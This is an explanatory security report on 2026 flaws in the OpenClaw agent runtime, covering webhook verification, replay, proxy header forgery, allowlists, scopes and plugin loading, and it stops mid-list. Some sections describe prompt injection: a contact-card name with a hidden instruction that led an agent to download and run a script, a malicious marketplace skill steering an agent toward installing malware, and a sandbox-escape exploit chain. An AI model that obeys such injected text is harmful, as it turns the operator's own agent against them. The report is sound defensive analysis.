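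A similar flaw, CVE-2026-26319, involved Telnyx, another telephone service, which signs deliveries with Ed25519. If the operator had not entered Telnyx's public key, OpenClaw's voice-call plugin accepted requests without checking their signatures, which engineers call failing open. Since version 2026.2.14, the plugin has failed closed, rejecting requests it cannot check. GCVE's *GHSA-4HG8-92X6-H2F3* (2026) notes that developers can still turn off verification for local testing, but the plugin then displays a prominent warning.

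The Twilio flaw came from a documented OpenClaw option for the free tier of ngrok, a tunnelling service that developers often use to give a program on a private computer a public web address. Twilio signs that public address, but the plugin sees a local one, so the signatures do not match. The option avoided the mismatch by skipping the signature check. OpenClaw's documentation called this "less secure", which understated the risk, because anyone who knew the public address could send a fabricated call event.

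The fix kept the setting but changed its effect. OSV's *GHSA-c37p-4qqg-3p76* (2026) reports that the plugin now reconstructs the public address from tunnel information and checks the signature against that address. OSV rates the flaw as medium severity. It affected only operators who had installed the voice-call plugin, turned on the setting and exposed the webhook.

That reconstruction is risky because it relies on "forwarded" headers, which any sender can write. An earlier flaw in the same plugin came from trusting these headers too readily. Corgea's *OpenClaw optional voice-call plugin* reports that version 2026.2.3 began ignoring them unless the operator had explicitly approved their source. The plugin's old Clawdbot package has no fixed version, so operators who still use it must move to the new package.

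Suwansathit and colleagues recommend one shared interface for verifying webhooks, with a common set of tests that every adapter must pass. These tests should include requests with no signature and settings with no key, because OpenClaw mishandled both. The interface would also have to support different kinds of signature, because Telnyx uses Ed25519 and Twilio's default method is not HMAC-SHA256 either. The paper's summary of the fixes as mandatory HMAC-SHA256 checks therefore cannot be right for Telnyx or for Twilio's default method.

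Even a mandatory check depends on how the operator manages the secret. GitLab's *GHSA-vcx4-4qxg-mfp4* (2026) describes a Telegram webhook that allowed unlimited guesses at a weak token. GitLab's *GHSA-275c-xpvc-jgfw* (2026) reports that old Slack and Zalo secrets could keep working after the operator had replaced them and reloaded the settings. An operator who replaced a leaked secret might therefore have remained exposed.

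### Replayed messages

A valid signature does not show that a request is new. According to effect-ak's *setWebhook*, a copy of Telegram's documentation, Telegram repeats a delivery if the receiving server does not confirm it, so duplicates can arise even without an attacker. An ordinary chatbot might answer twice, but an agent could repeat a payment or a file deletion.

OpenClaw's Nextcloud Talk adapter checked signatures but kept no lasting record of the requests it had handled. Nextcloud's signature covers a random value and the body, but no timestamp. Someone with a copy of an old request could therefore resend it and have it accepted after the agent restarted or its short-term record expired. OSV's *GHSA-r9q5-c7qc-p26w* (2026) describes the fix, in which the adapter keeps a permanent record of handled requests for each account and checks it before acting.

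In three other cases, the voice-call code checked for repeated requests, but an attacker could make an old request look new without invalidating its signature.

| Service | How an old request could look new | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Twilio | A changed header that the signature did not cover | 2026.2.26 (planned) |
| Plivo | The same address parameters in a different order | 2026.3.28 |
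| Telnyx | The same signature in a different text encoding | 2026.3.31 |

For Twilio, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25458* reports that the developers tied the replay check to the parts of the request that the signature check had verified. The replay check must treat two requests as equivalent if the signature check does. This principle also addresses the Plivo flaw described in VulnCheck's *Webhook Replay via Query Parameter Reordering in Plivo V3* and the Telnyx flaw described in GitLab's *GHSA-m958-864j-xq5w* (2026).

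All four attacks require a copy of a genuine signed request, which makes them harder than forging a message to an unprotected webhook, and the attacker can only repeat old instructions. The severity scores reflect these limits inconsistently. Under the same version of CVSS, the Nextcloud flaw scores 5.3 and the Plivo flaw 8.2, although both cause the agent to process a message twice.

### Forged headers behind a trusted proxy

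Some organizations put a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests and passes them on, in front of OpenClaw's gateway. OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy auth* describes a mode where this proxy handles all logins. After a person logs in, the proxy adds a header with their identity, such as an email address. The gateway checks that the request came from the proxy's network address and then accepts the identity in the header.

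The gateway does not check a signature on this header, so the arrangement is safe only if nobody else can send requests from an address the gateway trusts and the proxy removes any identity header that a visitor has supplied. Slack's documentation gives a similar warning about an alternative to signatures, in which a front-end server checks Slack's certificate and reports the result in a header. The developer must make sure that the incoming request did not already contain that header.

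CVE-2026-53832 arose when the proxy and the gateway ran on the same computer. The proxy's requests then came from the computer's local address, so the operator had to put that address on the trusted list. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* explains that any other program on the computer could then connect directly to the gateway and supply the operator's identity. The gateway treated the local address as proof that the proxy had sent the request, but the address only identified the computer.

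Since version 2026.5.18, the gateway has by default rejected identity headers sent from the computer it runs on. Operators who need a proxy on that computer can make the gateway accept these headers again, but the documentation warns that it will then trust every local program as much as the proxy. The documentation recommends blocking direct access to the gateway and requiring extra headers that the proxy adds. The extra headers may do little to stop a local program, though, because OpenClaw's documentation says only that the gateway checks that they are present, and the program could add them too.

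The published scores are based on different routes of attack. GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 and classifies it as exploitable over a network with some action by a user. OSV's *CVE-2026-53832* (2026) rates it 7.4 and classifies it as a local attack, which fits the description better. But requiring local access is a weaker barrier on a computer where an agent runs commands, because someone who manipulated the model might be able to make it contact the gateway.

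The BlueBubbles adapter had a related flaw that outsiders could exploit more directly. It accepted any webhook request from the local computer, even without the correct password. According to GitLab, proxies and tunnels typically pass outside traffic to the gateway over a local connection, so an outsider's request could appear local and bypass the password check.

### What email and telephone channels can prove

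Email providers use three standards to check where a message came from. One of them, SPF, lets the owner of a domain such as example.com publish a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks the sending server against that list. But SPF checks only the domain in a return address used during delivery, which can differ from the "From" address that the reader sees.

With DKIM, the sending domain signs a message's body and selected headers, and the recipient's server checks the signature with a public key that the domain publishes. A valid signature shows that the signed parts are unaltered, but the signing domain can differ from the one in the "From" line. DMARC therefore requires SPF or DKIM to pass for a domain that matches the "From" address. The domain's owner also states what receivers should do with messages that fail. Some owners request only reports, so a forged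 message may still reach the inbox.

Passing all three checks authenticates a domain, not a person. If a message from dan@example.com passes, example.com's mail system probably sent it. Whether Dan wrote it depends on how well the company protects his account and whether it prevents colleagues from using his address. An attacker can also register a similar-looking domain and set it up to pass all three checks. In Varonis's test, the request from "Dan" came from an outside Gmail account, so it could have passed every check even though Dan didn't write it.

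The receiving mail server usually records the results in a header, but a sender can include a fake header of the same kind. So the agent should use only the results that its own mail provider added, much as a gateway should accept an identity header only from its proxy.

Telephone calls provide weaker evidence. A signed Twilio or Telnyx event shows that the service reported a call, but the calling side supplies the caller's number and may forge it. Carriers in the United States and some other countries sign caller information under the STIR/SHAKEN system. At its highest level, the originating carrier confirms that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. But older network equipment can drop this signature, and even a valid one does not identify the person speaking.

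GitLab describes a flaw in OpenClaw's voice-call plugin that let anonymous and unapproved callers reach the agent even when the operator had restricted access to a list of approved numbers. Enforcing the list keeps out callers who don't disguise their numbers, but someone who forges an approved number could still get through. Calling the approved number back is a better check, because forging a number does not redirect its incoming calls. It still fails if someone has stolen the phone or persuaded the carrier to transfer the number to another SIM card.

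### Stolen accounts

On every channel, a message can come from the messaging service even though someone other than the operator wrote it. If someone steals the operator's Slack password or picks up their unlocked phone, Slack will sign the thief's messages as it signs the operator's, with a recent timestamp and a user ID that is on the allowlist. Slack's sample delivery identifies the workspace, channel, user and command, but contains nothing about the device or how the user logged in. An agent that receives only this information has no technical evidence that a different person is typing.

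Unusual requests might arouse suspicion, but operators make them too, especially in emergencies. Stronger evidence of who sent a message has to come from outside the account, for example from a signing key that the thief does not have. Without such evidence, an operator who discovers the theft needs to remove the account from the agent's allowlist or stop the agent until they recover the account. Changing the webhook secret would not help, because the thief's messages still come through Slack.

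## What goes wrong when the sender is known but permissions are checked badly?

An agent can know who sent a message and still let that sender do too much. In many of OpenClaw's advisories, the agent runtime gave people and programs using their own identities more authority than the operator had intended. They were colleagues in a group chat, clients with a limited login or participants in a thread.

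### Empty lists that admitted everyone

An operator who has not added anyone to an allowlist probably expects the agent to ignore strangers, but a programmer may take the empty list to mean that the operator wants no restriction.

OpenClaw's BlueBubbles adapter for iMessage was supposed to require pairing by default before it took instructions from unknown senders. It used a shared function to check whether a sender was on the allowlist. OSV's *GHSA-jwf4-8wf4-jf2m* (2026) explains that this function returned "allowed" whenever the list was empty, so an adapter with no approved contacts could take instructions from anyone who messaged it. Adding a single entry made the check work, so an operator who listed their own number before testing would have seen the agent correctly reject strangers.

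The flaw, CVE-2026-22170, has a severity score of only 5.3. OpenClaw's developers reasoned that the plugin is optional and that strangers can rarely reach a personal Apple account used this way, although they accepted that the risk is higher if the address is public or the agent has broad permissions. In version 2026.2.22, they changed the shared function so that an empty list admits nobody. They also made messages and reactions use the same decision code, because two copies of a rule tend to become inconsistent over time.

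The Microsoft Teams plugin had a similar fault until version 2026.3.8. It used one list for the teams and channels where the agent could respond and another for the people it could answer there. According to Positive Technologies' *CVE-2026-34509*, if the operator filled in the first list and left the second empty, anyone in a listed channel could trigger the agent. Some operators may have wanted that, but others would have had no warning that a blank list allowed everyone in the channel. Requiring an explicit entry for "everyone" would show whether the operator intended to give that access.

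### Permission that carried over to another place

Approving someone for private chats does not mean they may command the agent in a group, where other people read its answers and the conversation may contain other people's information. OpenClaw's iMessage adapter treated anyone the operator had approved for direct messages as approved in group chats too, even if the operator had left them off the group's list. The harm depends on the set-up. If the agent has the same tools and information in both places, that person gains little, because they could already give the same order privately.

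A more serious case involved the chat command for editing allowlists. According to GitLab's *GHSA-vc32-h5mq-453v* (2026), an approved sender who was not an owner could try to change the allowlist for a different channel. For example, someone allowed to talk to the agent on Discord might have been able to add an accomplice on Telegram. Version 2026.4.8 fixed the flaw.

The published CVSS 3.1 scores for this flaw are hard to reconcile. OSV's *GHSA-vc32-h5mq-453v* (2026) rates it 4.3 for a loss of integrity, which fits an unauthorized edit. GitLab rates it 3.3 for a loss of availability alone, which would mean the attacker could only disrupt the service.

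A gateway can also apply the wrong account's permissions to a genuine message. GitLab describes a Google Chat flaw that arose when several accounts received events at the same web address. If an event passed verification for more than one account, the gateway assigned it to the first match, which could be the wrong account.

### Routes that skipped the check

On Discord, a user can reach an OpenClaw agent by typing an ordinary message or choosing a slash command from a menu, and OpenClaw handles the two with different code. The operator can restrict the agent to a list of group conversations, but slash commands and their autocomplete suggestions bypassed that list. The flaw, CVE-2026-41348, was still present in version 2026.3.28. According to Vulners' *GHSA-RVVF-6VH3-9J43 OpenClaw*, the developers judged it "narrow" and of moderate severity because only people with some existing Discord authorization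 could use it.

An operator can set Slack direct messages to "open", which lets anyone in the workspace chat with the agent, but the slash-command code also treated this setting as permission to run privileged commands. NVD's *CVE-2026-28392* (2026) lists versions before 2026.2.14 as vulnerable. The record's first severity score was 9.8, based on a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A day later, the security company VulnCheck replaced it with a score of 7.5, based only on the loss of integrity.

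Button presses and form submissions on Slack could also bypass sender checks in some cases. CVELogic's *Slack interactive callbacks could skip configured sender checks in some shared-workspace flows* describes how an unauthorized workspace member could add text to an agent's active session as a system event. The flaw did not let outsiders in or, by itself, give control of the computer, and version 2026.2.25 fixed it.

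Suwansathit and colleagues argue that OpenClaw's main structural weakness is that each layer of the program, and often each place in the code that starts an action, decides separately what to trust. A developer who adds a new kind of button or command therefore has to remember every check that applies to the old ones.

### A limited login that could edit the allowlist

Programs and browser pages can also connect directly to OpenClaw's gateway, and their logins carry scopes, which are named sets of permissions. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* defines about ten. A login with the write scope can send messages and use tools, but changing the configuration requires the admin scope.

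Suppose an operator gives a home dashboard a write login so that it can send the agent reminders. If someone takes over the dashboard, they should not be able to decide who else may command the agent. Until version 2026.3.24, they could do so as follows:

1. The dashboard asks the gateway to change the settings directly. The gateway sees that the login lacks the admin scope and refuses.
2. The dashboard sends a chat message that contains the command for editing the allowlist. Sending a message needs only the write scope, so the gateway accepts it.
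3. The gateway recognizes the message as a command and passes it straight to the command's code without involving the language model.
4. That code checks whether the sender may give commands at all. The dashboard may, so the check passes. Nothing checks for the admin scope.
5. The code saves a new entry in the allowlist, and the person named there can now message the agent from their own account.

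An operator who discovered the break-in and cancelled the dashboard's access would also have to inspect the allowlist. Otherwise, the new entry would remain and the attacker could continue through Telegram.

| Way to change protected settings | Scope needed before 2026.3.24 | Scope needed since |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request to the gateway | Admin | Admin |
| Chat commands for general settings and plugins | Admin | Admin |
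| Chat command for the allowlist | Write | Admin |

GitLab's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* (2026) reports that the developers had already added admin checks to the commands for settings and plugins but had missed this one. In a second advisory, Corgea gives the same flaw a score of 6.5 and traces it back to version 2026.1.20. Corgea also lists earlier advisories for the same kind of mistake in two other chat commands, so the developers had evidently been fixing the commands one at a time.

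GitLab's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* (2026), published in July, describes another form of the same problem. A client with limited permissions could send a message through the gateway that inherited a reply route from an outside chat service. The gateway had a scope check for its own clients this time, but it could wrongly treat such a message as a command from the chat service and skip the check. A check inside the code that saves the settings would be harder to avoid, because every change has to pass through that code.

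### A client that declared itself the owner

In May 2026, the data-security company Cyera published four OpenClaw flaws that an attacker could combine. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) describes three that let an attacker read or write files outside a sandbox or obtain secrets from the agent's environment. The fourth, CVE-2026-44118, was an authorization failure.

One flaw affected a connection that local programs use to reach OpenClaw's tools through the Model Context Protocol. Each request carried a token showing that the program was allowed to connect, and a flag called "senderIsOwner" indicating whether the request came from the agent's owner. The requesting program set the flag itself, and OpenClaw accepted it without comparing it with the authenticated session (The Hacker News, 2026). Any local program with a valid token could therefore claim to be the owner and use tools reserved for owners.

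Cyera scores the flaw at 7.8. An attacker would need to run code on the computer and hold a token, but the rest of the chain could supply both. A malicious plugin or a successful prompt injection would first run code inside the sandbox. Two of the other flaws could then expose credentials, including, according to Cyera, tokens of this kind. Claiming ownership would give the attacker control of the gateway's configuration and scheduled jobs, and the remaining flaw would let them leave a backdoor. OpenClaw's developers fixed all four flaws on April 23, before Cyera published them.

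The gateway already had the information it needed to check whether a login belonged to an owner. The safe design determines ownership from the login and ignores anything the client claims about itself.

### Unauthorized text in an authorized message

Allowlists determine who can trigger the agent. But the model then reads much more than the triggering message, and some of that text may come from people the operator excluded.

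Suppose an operator allows only Alice to command an agent on Slack. Sam, who is not authorized, posts an instruction in a thread, and the agent correctly ignores it. Later, Alice replies in the same thread and asks the agent for help. The adapter fetches the earlier messages for context, including Sam's, so the model receives his instruction as part of a request that passed every check.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-41358* (2026) describes this Slack flaw and lists 2026.4.2 as the version that began filtering thread history by sender. Version 2026.3.31 fixed the same problem in Teams, where the adapter fetched history through Microsoft's programming interface. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.4.2* scores the Slack flaw at 2.3, while VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.3.31* scores the Teams flaw at 5.3 and classifies it as a confused-deputy problem. The Slack score is lower partly because VulnCheck assumed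 that an approved user has to act first, which seems equally true on Teams.

Filtering can also remove text that the agent needs for its task. If Alice asks for a summary of the thread, she probably wants Sam's comments included. Similarly, people often quote a stranger's message so that the agent will read it. In these cases, the runtime has to include the text without giving it the authority of the person who passed it on.

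Trusting an approved sender can go badly wrong when that person cannot see all the text they are sending, as the security company Imperva showed in June 2026. In its *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, an attacker sends the operator a contact card with an instruction hidden far along in the name field. The phone's screen cuts the name short, so the operator sees an ordinary contact and shares it with their agent, perhaps to ask about the person's business.

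OpenClaw inserted the contact's name directly into the text for the model, between angle brackets. A name can contain angle brackets too, so the model could not reliably separate the name from the operator's text that followed. In Imperva's test with a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent downloaded and ran a script from the researchers' server. The script only created an empty file to prove that it had run. The same method worked with vCard contact files and with labels on shared map locations.

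An instruction hidden in an image failed, which Imperva plausibly attributes to models having seen many such attacks in training. However, Imperva tested one model and reports no success rates, so the comparison is weak evidence about which methods models resist. The finding about how OpenClaw handles contacts does not depend on that comparison. The runtime already put markers around web pages to flag them as untrusted, but not around contacts and locations. Imperva found similar handling in other assistants and notes that no common standard governs how messaging data should reach a model.

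OpenClaw's agents can send messages to one another's sessions. Language model software normally labels each message in a conversation with a role, such as "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. OpenClaw stored messages from other sessions under the user role, as if the user had typed them. An agent that had read a hostile web page in one session could therefore pass an instruction from it to another session, where it would look like the user's own.

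### Provenance labels and their limits

OpenClaw's developers responded to several of these problems with provenance labels, which record where text came from and stay attached to it. Messages between sessions now carry a label that distinguishes them from what the user typed. Since version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw has passed contact names, vCard fields and location labels to the model in a separate section for untrusted metadata instead of inside the operator's message.

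In OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, new messages store the sender's verified identity separately from the display name, according to OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode*. Plugins that modify saved messages can remove this identity but cannot replace it with another trusted one. If an older message lacks enough evidence to identify its author, the software leaves the author unidentified instead of guessing from a matching account number, which avoids repeating the mistake behind the display-name flaws.

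Labeling text as untrusted gives the model a better chance of recognizing it, but the model may still follow an instruction in that text. Labels can prevent the resulting action only if ordinary code also uses them, for example by requiring approval for commands that follow from untrusted material.

The labels can also be incomplete. In a shared session, one person can add a message while the agent is working on another's request, and the runtime may merge the two. OpenClaw therefore describes its record of who said what as "best-effort". The participant history shows who contributed to the session, but not which words each person wrote.

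OpenClaw 2.0 by design lets one person's text run with another person's authority. A participant who may only make suggestions can write a message for someone else to accept. Once accepted, the message runs with the accepting person's access and reaches the agent as that person's message, with the author's name only in a note underneath. This is reasonable if the person accepting it reads it carefully, much as a manager is responsible for a letter that an assistant drafted. But if they accept it in a hurry, the suggestion still runs with their full authority.

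### The September 2026 advisories

On September 26, 2026, VulnCheck published new records about OpenClaw's channel adapters. Two of them show that the earlier fixes did not cover some kinds of conversations and actions.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) concerns Slack direct messages with more than two people. Participants who were not on the sender allowlist could trigger the agent and use the tools and data meant for approved users. These conversations are private like direct messages but have several members like channels, so they are easy to overlook when the code has separate rules for direct messages and channels. The flaw scores 8.7, far above the 2.3 for the flaw in Slack's thread history, because excluded participants could instruct the agent directly instead of waiting for an approved user to bring in their text.

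OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100582* (2026) describes a flaw in how agents read messages on someone's behalf. Operators can list the channels from which an agent may retrieve messages, but the adapters for Teams, Feishu, Matrix and Google Chat did not apply that list when a request named a specific channel. Suppose an agent's account belongs to both a general channel and a management channel, and the operator has excluded the management channel from reading. A person with limited permissions in the general channel could still retrieve messages from the management channel by naming it in a request to the agent. They could retrieve reactions, pinned messages and membership lists in the same way.

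The agent is a confused deputy because it uses its own account's access to answer someone who lacks that access. How much information is exposed depends on which rooms the account has joined. The advisory mentions a "steered agent", meaning that prompt injection could cause the same request even if every human participant behaved well. The flaw scores 7.1 and harms only confidentiality.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-53815* (2026) had already reported in July that requests to read messages could skip the channel allowlist. The later advisory shows that the problem remained in four adapters when a request named its target. Version 2026.8.1 fixed both September flaws, so operators who installed it on release were protected before the details became public.

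### The dispute over trusted operators

OpenClaw's developers do not regard every missing restriction between users as a vulnerability, because the project assumes that each gateway serves one trusted group. OpenClaw's security documentation lists types of reports that they normally close without action, including claims that depend on hostile people sharing a gateway and complaints that a logged-in operator can read other sessions on the same gateway.

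The technical argument for this is sound. If an agent can run shell commands without a sandbox, anyone allowed to give it orders may be able to read the files where it stores conversations and passwords. A rule that hides one user's conversation from another would offer little protection, because the second user could ask the agent to open the file. The developers recommend separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. The operating system can then keep them apart even if the agent misbehaves. The developers describe OpenClaw's own command approvals as guardrails against mistakes, not as a way to isolate hostile users from each other.

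The assumption that operators and installed plugins are trusted does not excuse every flaw. In GitLab's July record, the developers explain that this trust holds unless someone crosses a separate boundary, such as an allowlist, an approval or a sandbox. The person who reported the allowlist-command flaw argued on these terms, asking for a check that OpenClaw already applied to similar commands rather than a new barrier between users. The developers accepted the report and fixed the flaw within a day or so of the version in which the reporter had confirmed it.

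OpenClaw's developers also do not trust the language model the way they trust operators. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* concerns changes that an agent could make to the gateway's saved configuration. Only an owner could start the process, but the developers still rated the flaw as high severity because the model "is not a trusted principal". Before version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw blocked a list of forbidden changes. It now permits only a short list of safe ones.

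Critics argue that the single-operator assumption does not match how people use the software. United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* accepts that the design is right for a personal assistant on one's own computer but calls it a security failure at organizational scale. Its main example is OpenClaw's default of combining conversations into one context, which could show one user's history, files and access keys to another when several people use the same deployment. Cyera describes companies using OpenClaw for IT support and customer service. A customer-service agent takes messages from the public, who cannot reasonably be treated as a trusted team.

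The university's remedy is to isolate OpenClaw, and the developers also tell organizations to isolate users. The two sides disagree mainly about who should provide the isolation and how much protection an operator should get by default.

OpenClaw's default limits on which sessions an agent can see loosened during 2026, contrary to what critics wanted. In February, the developers tightened the tools that let an agent look at other sessions, after finding that some shared deployments exposed more than their operators intended. A copy of the documentation from that month says that, by default, an agent could see only its current session and any sessions started from it. By September, the default let any agent with tools running outside a sandbox see every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. Sandboxed agents can still see only their own group of sessions, but agents outside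 the sandbox can read those sessions too. The developers defend the wider default as consistent with having one trusted group per gateway, and operators can narrow it.

### Shared sessions in OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw's August release made shared use a prominent feature. Several people can now join the same session, see who started it and assign it to someone else. OpenClaw describes the agent as able to become "multiplayer with your family or team", and says its developers wanted to hand work to one another without losing the agent's context.

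According to OpenClaw's documentation for this mode, anyone allowed to give a shared agent orders can use all of its abilities. The labels that show who owns a session are only for convenience, and administrators can always see drafts, which keep unfinished work out of colleagues' sidebars.

Some of the new controls do restrict people, though. An operator can assign named roles that prevent someone from reading other people's sessions, limit which agents they may use or require a sandbox. A role can reduce a login's permissions but cannot add to them, and changing someone's role immediately closes their connections. These are authorization checks, and bypassing them could matter a great deal to a family or company that relied on them. But OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* describes them as a way to organize people who already trust each other, and they are off unless the operator sets them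 up.

A parent who gives a child a restricted role, or a manager who marks a session as a draft, may reasonably expect privacy that the developers do not promise. The documentation is clear on this point, but a person invited into a shared session may never read it. For groups that need firm separation, OpenClaw offers a tool that runs each customer or organization in its own container with separate credentials and network access. As of late 2026, the developers still label that tool experimental.

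## How do unverified plugins get loaded and run?

A plugin's code runs as part of the agent, so someone who gets a plugin loaded does not have to get messages past a channel adapter to give the agent orders. The plugin loader, the part of the runtime that finds and starts this code, has run unapproved code in at least two agents.

### What a plugin loader does

A loader finds candidate plugins, resolves each name to specific files, loads the code, which also runs it, and then registers what the plugin offers. Each stage needs a different check.

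| Stage | Check that belongs there |
|---|---|
| Discover | Could anyone except the operator have put files in this folder? |
| Resolve | Is this the code that the named maker published? |
| Just before loading | Did the operator approve this plugin from this source? |
| Register | Is the plugin offering only what its manifest declared? |

A check at registration can catch an honest developer's mistake, but a malicious plugin has already had its chance by then.

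According to *Plugin load pipeline and registry*, OpenClaw rejects a candidate plugin early if its starting file is outside its own folder, if every user of the computer can write to that folder, or if the files belong to a different user account. These checks make it harder for one user of a shared computer to plant a plugin for another, but they don't identify who wrote the code. Files that an operator downloads normally belong to the operator, so a hostile plugin inside a download could pass all three checks.

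When a plugin needs the operator's consent, OpenClaw inspects its files again after the operator approves it. Otherwise, someone could present a harmless plugin and swap its files while the request was waiting.

Relying on names can cause errors in a plugin loader, as it can in a channel adapter. According to OpenClaw's *Plugins*, the loader searches any folders listed in the settings, then the current workspace, then the operator's home folder, and finally the plugins shipped with OpenClaw, and it uses the first match. A plugin in a project folder could therefore be loaded instead of a bundled one with the same name, so an approval should cover where the plugin came from as well as its name. An empty plugin allowlist still means "no restriction", although OpenClaw's developers stopped treating empty allowlists for message senders that way after the BlueBubbles flaw.

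### Plugins, skills and MCP servers

How much damage an unchecked extension can do depends on where it runs.

| Extension | Where it runs | What it can reach without the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Native plugin | Inside the gateway's process | Everything the gateway can reach |
| Skill text | Nowhere, because the model only reads it | Nothing |
| Local MCP server | In its own process on the operator's computer | Whatever the account that started it can reach, unless something confines it |
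| Remote MCP server | On someone else's computer | What the agent sends to it |

OpenClaw's developers treat native plugins as trusted code. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) mainly clarifies that this trust includes a plugin's ability to run commands. But it also lists a severity score of 5.3 and a fixed version, so a simple count of OpenClaw's flaws would include it.

A skill's text has no effect until the model or the operator acts on it. Commands the model runs still go through whatever tool checks the operator has set up, which by default do not include an approval prompt. Those checks do not apply if the text persuades the operator to act instead.

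An MCP server is a separate program, so it does not share the gateway's memory or automatically hold its chat credentials. But *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues) cites audits in which local servers enabled serious attacks with the privileges of the program that used them. Both local and remote servers also supply tool descriptions, which a model may treat as instructions, and the server's maker can change those descriptions after the operator has approved the server.

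Administrators of Anthropic's Claude desktop app can allow, require approval for, or block each tool on a managed MCP server. But Anthropic's security scan for skills and plugins does not cover MCP servers. Anthropic turned that scan on by default for Enterprise customers who had not chosen a setting before October 2, 2026.

### Plugins in a downloaded project

Before version 2026.3.12, OpenClaw searched the current project folder for plugins and loaded any it found, without requiring installation or asking the user. Developers often download a stranger's repository and open it with an agent, perhaps to ask what the code does or whether it is safe. Opening it in one of these earlier OpenClaw versions could run the stranger's code. GCVE's *GHSA-99QW-6MR3-36QR* (2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-32920.

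An attacker only had to put a plugin in a repository and get someone to start OpenClaw there. The plugin ran with the victim's privileges as soon as OpenClaw started. The attacker did not need an account on the victim's computer, a place on any allowlist or any influence over the model.

OpenClaw's defaults were the wrong way round in February 2026. According to a copy of its documentation from that month, bundled plugins were off until the operator enabled them, but plugins in a project folder could load without being enabled. If the operator had no plugin allowlist, OpenClaw logged a warning at startup that named the plugins it had found. The warning didn't stop the plugins from running, and few people read the log before they start work.

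The fix requires the operator to mark a project's plugins as trusted before they run, which is the right point to ask for consent. It still relies on the operator's judgment, since a hostile repository's plugins will run if the operator trusts them.

The same mistake remained in two other places. When OpenClaw looked up how to set up a model provider, it could fall back to the current folder. Running an ordinary status command inside a hostile repository could therefore execute that repository's setup code, according to GitLab's *GHSA-r39h-4c2p-3jxp* (2026), which lists 2026.4.23 as the fixed version. A month later, the developers fixed the discovery process used during setup, which also loaded untrusted project plugins. OffSeq's *GHSA-7m8v-vm4p-2vf4* lists no confirmed patch, but it describes the flaw as affecting only versions before 2026.5.22, so operators should treat that version as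 the minimum.

Until version 2026.3.31, a failed security scan did not stop an operator from installing a plugin. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41377* notes that operators saw a warning and had to choose to continue, so unlike the project-folder flaw, this one required a careless decision.

### PraisonAI's plugin folders

PraisonAI, an open-source system for running teams of agents, had a simpler loader with a similar fault. Its plugin manager ran every Python file it found in two folders, one in the current project and the other in the user's home folder. NVD's *CVE-2026-61446* (2026) reports that the manager didn't check signatures, verify the files' integrity or confine the code. The flaw affects versions of the praisonaiagents package before 1.6.78.

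To exploit it, an attacker had to get a file into one of those folders before the plugin system started. NVD's examples are a compromised dependency, a supply-chain attack and path traversal, which tricks a program into saving files outside the intended folder. An attacker could probably also have put the file in a repository for the user to download, because one of the folders belongs to the project.

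The risk is harder to judge when the plugin folder is in the user's home folder. An attacker who can write anywhere in the home folder can usually run code by other means, such as editing a file that the command line reads at startup, so the plugin folder adds little. The plugin folder matters more when the attacker can write only certain files or only to certain places, because a loader that runs any Python file gives that attacker full control of the user's account.

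PraisonAI's developers had already tried to restrict the loading of local code. Version 4.6.32 of the main PraisonAI package required the operator to turn on a setting before certain functions would run local tool files. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47398* reports that the developers missed two other places where the package ran files named in a configuration file, and that they fixed both in 4.6.40. The plugin manager flaw became public in July 2026. As in OpenClaw, each place that could run code had its own check or none, so adding a check to one did not protect the others.

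### Why the scores differ

Published severity scores for these flaws range from 7.8 to 8.6. Most of the variation comes from how the scorers described the attack.

| Flaw | Scorer and CVSS version | Route | Must the victim act? | Loss of availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw project plugins | GitLab, 3.1 | Network | Yes | None | 8.1 |
| OpenClaw project plugins | VulnCheck, 4.0 | Local | No | High | 8.6 |
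| OpenClaw setup code | GitLab, 3.1 | Local | Yes | High | 7.8 |
| PraisonAI plugin folders | Positive Technologies, 3.1 | Local | No | High | 8.4 |
| PraisonAI plugin folders | VulnCheck, 4.0 | Local | No | High | 8.6 |

GitLab's *GHSA-99qw-6mr3-36qr* (2026) classifies the project-plugin flaw as a network attack, presumably because the repository arrives over the network. NVD's *CVE-2026-32920* (2026) carries VulnCheck's assessment, which classifies the attack as local because the code runs on the victim's machine. CVSS guidance favors "local" when an attacker relies on someone opening a malicious file. But VulnCheck also assumes that the victim does nothing, although the victim has to start OpenClaw in the hostile folder. GitLab counts no loss of availability, although code with the user's full privileges could delete the user's files.

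The score for the setup-code flaw, a nearly identical attack, is based on local access, a victim who must act, and all three kinds of harm. This combines the more convincing half of each assessment. Scored the same way, the project-plugin flaw would also get 7.8 under CVSS version 3.1.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61446* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists both PraisonAI scores, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-60143* (2026) gives the assumptions behind the lower one. Both scores assume the same attack and differ only because the two versions of CVSS use different formulas. VulnCheck gave the PraisonAI and OpenClaw flaws the same ratings, even though the PraisonAI attacker has to get a file into a particular folder and the OpenClaw attacker has to publish a repository and wait. An operator comparing the two flaws should look at those requirements before the scores.

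### The yahoofinance skill

In early 2026, a user of ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, published a skill called "yahoofinance" that appeared to look up stock data but had no such function. Suwansathit and colleagues examined the skill and found that its instructions were meant to get malware onto the operator's computer.

The attack worked in four steps:

1. The operator installed the skill, and OpenClaw copied it into the agent's workspace. The runtime did not check a signature or compare the files with a manifest of expected fingerprints.
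2. At the start of a session, OpenClaw placed the skill's text in the model's context, where it carried the operator's authority. The text said that financial data required a helper program, whose name made it sound like part of OpenClaw.
3. The agent passed this requirement on to the operator, with a download for Windows or a command to paste into the terminal on a Mac.
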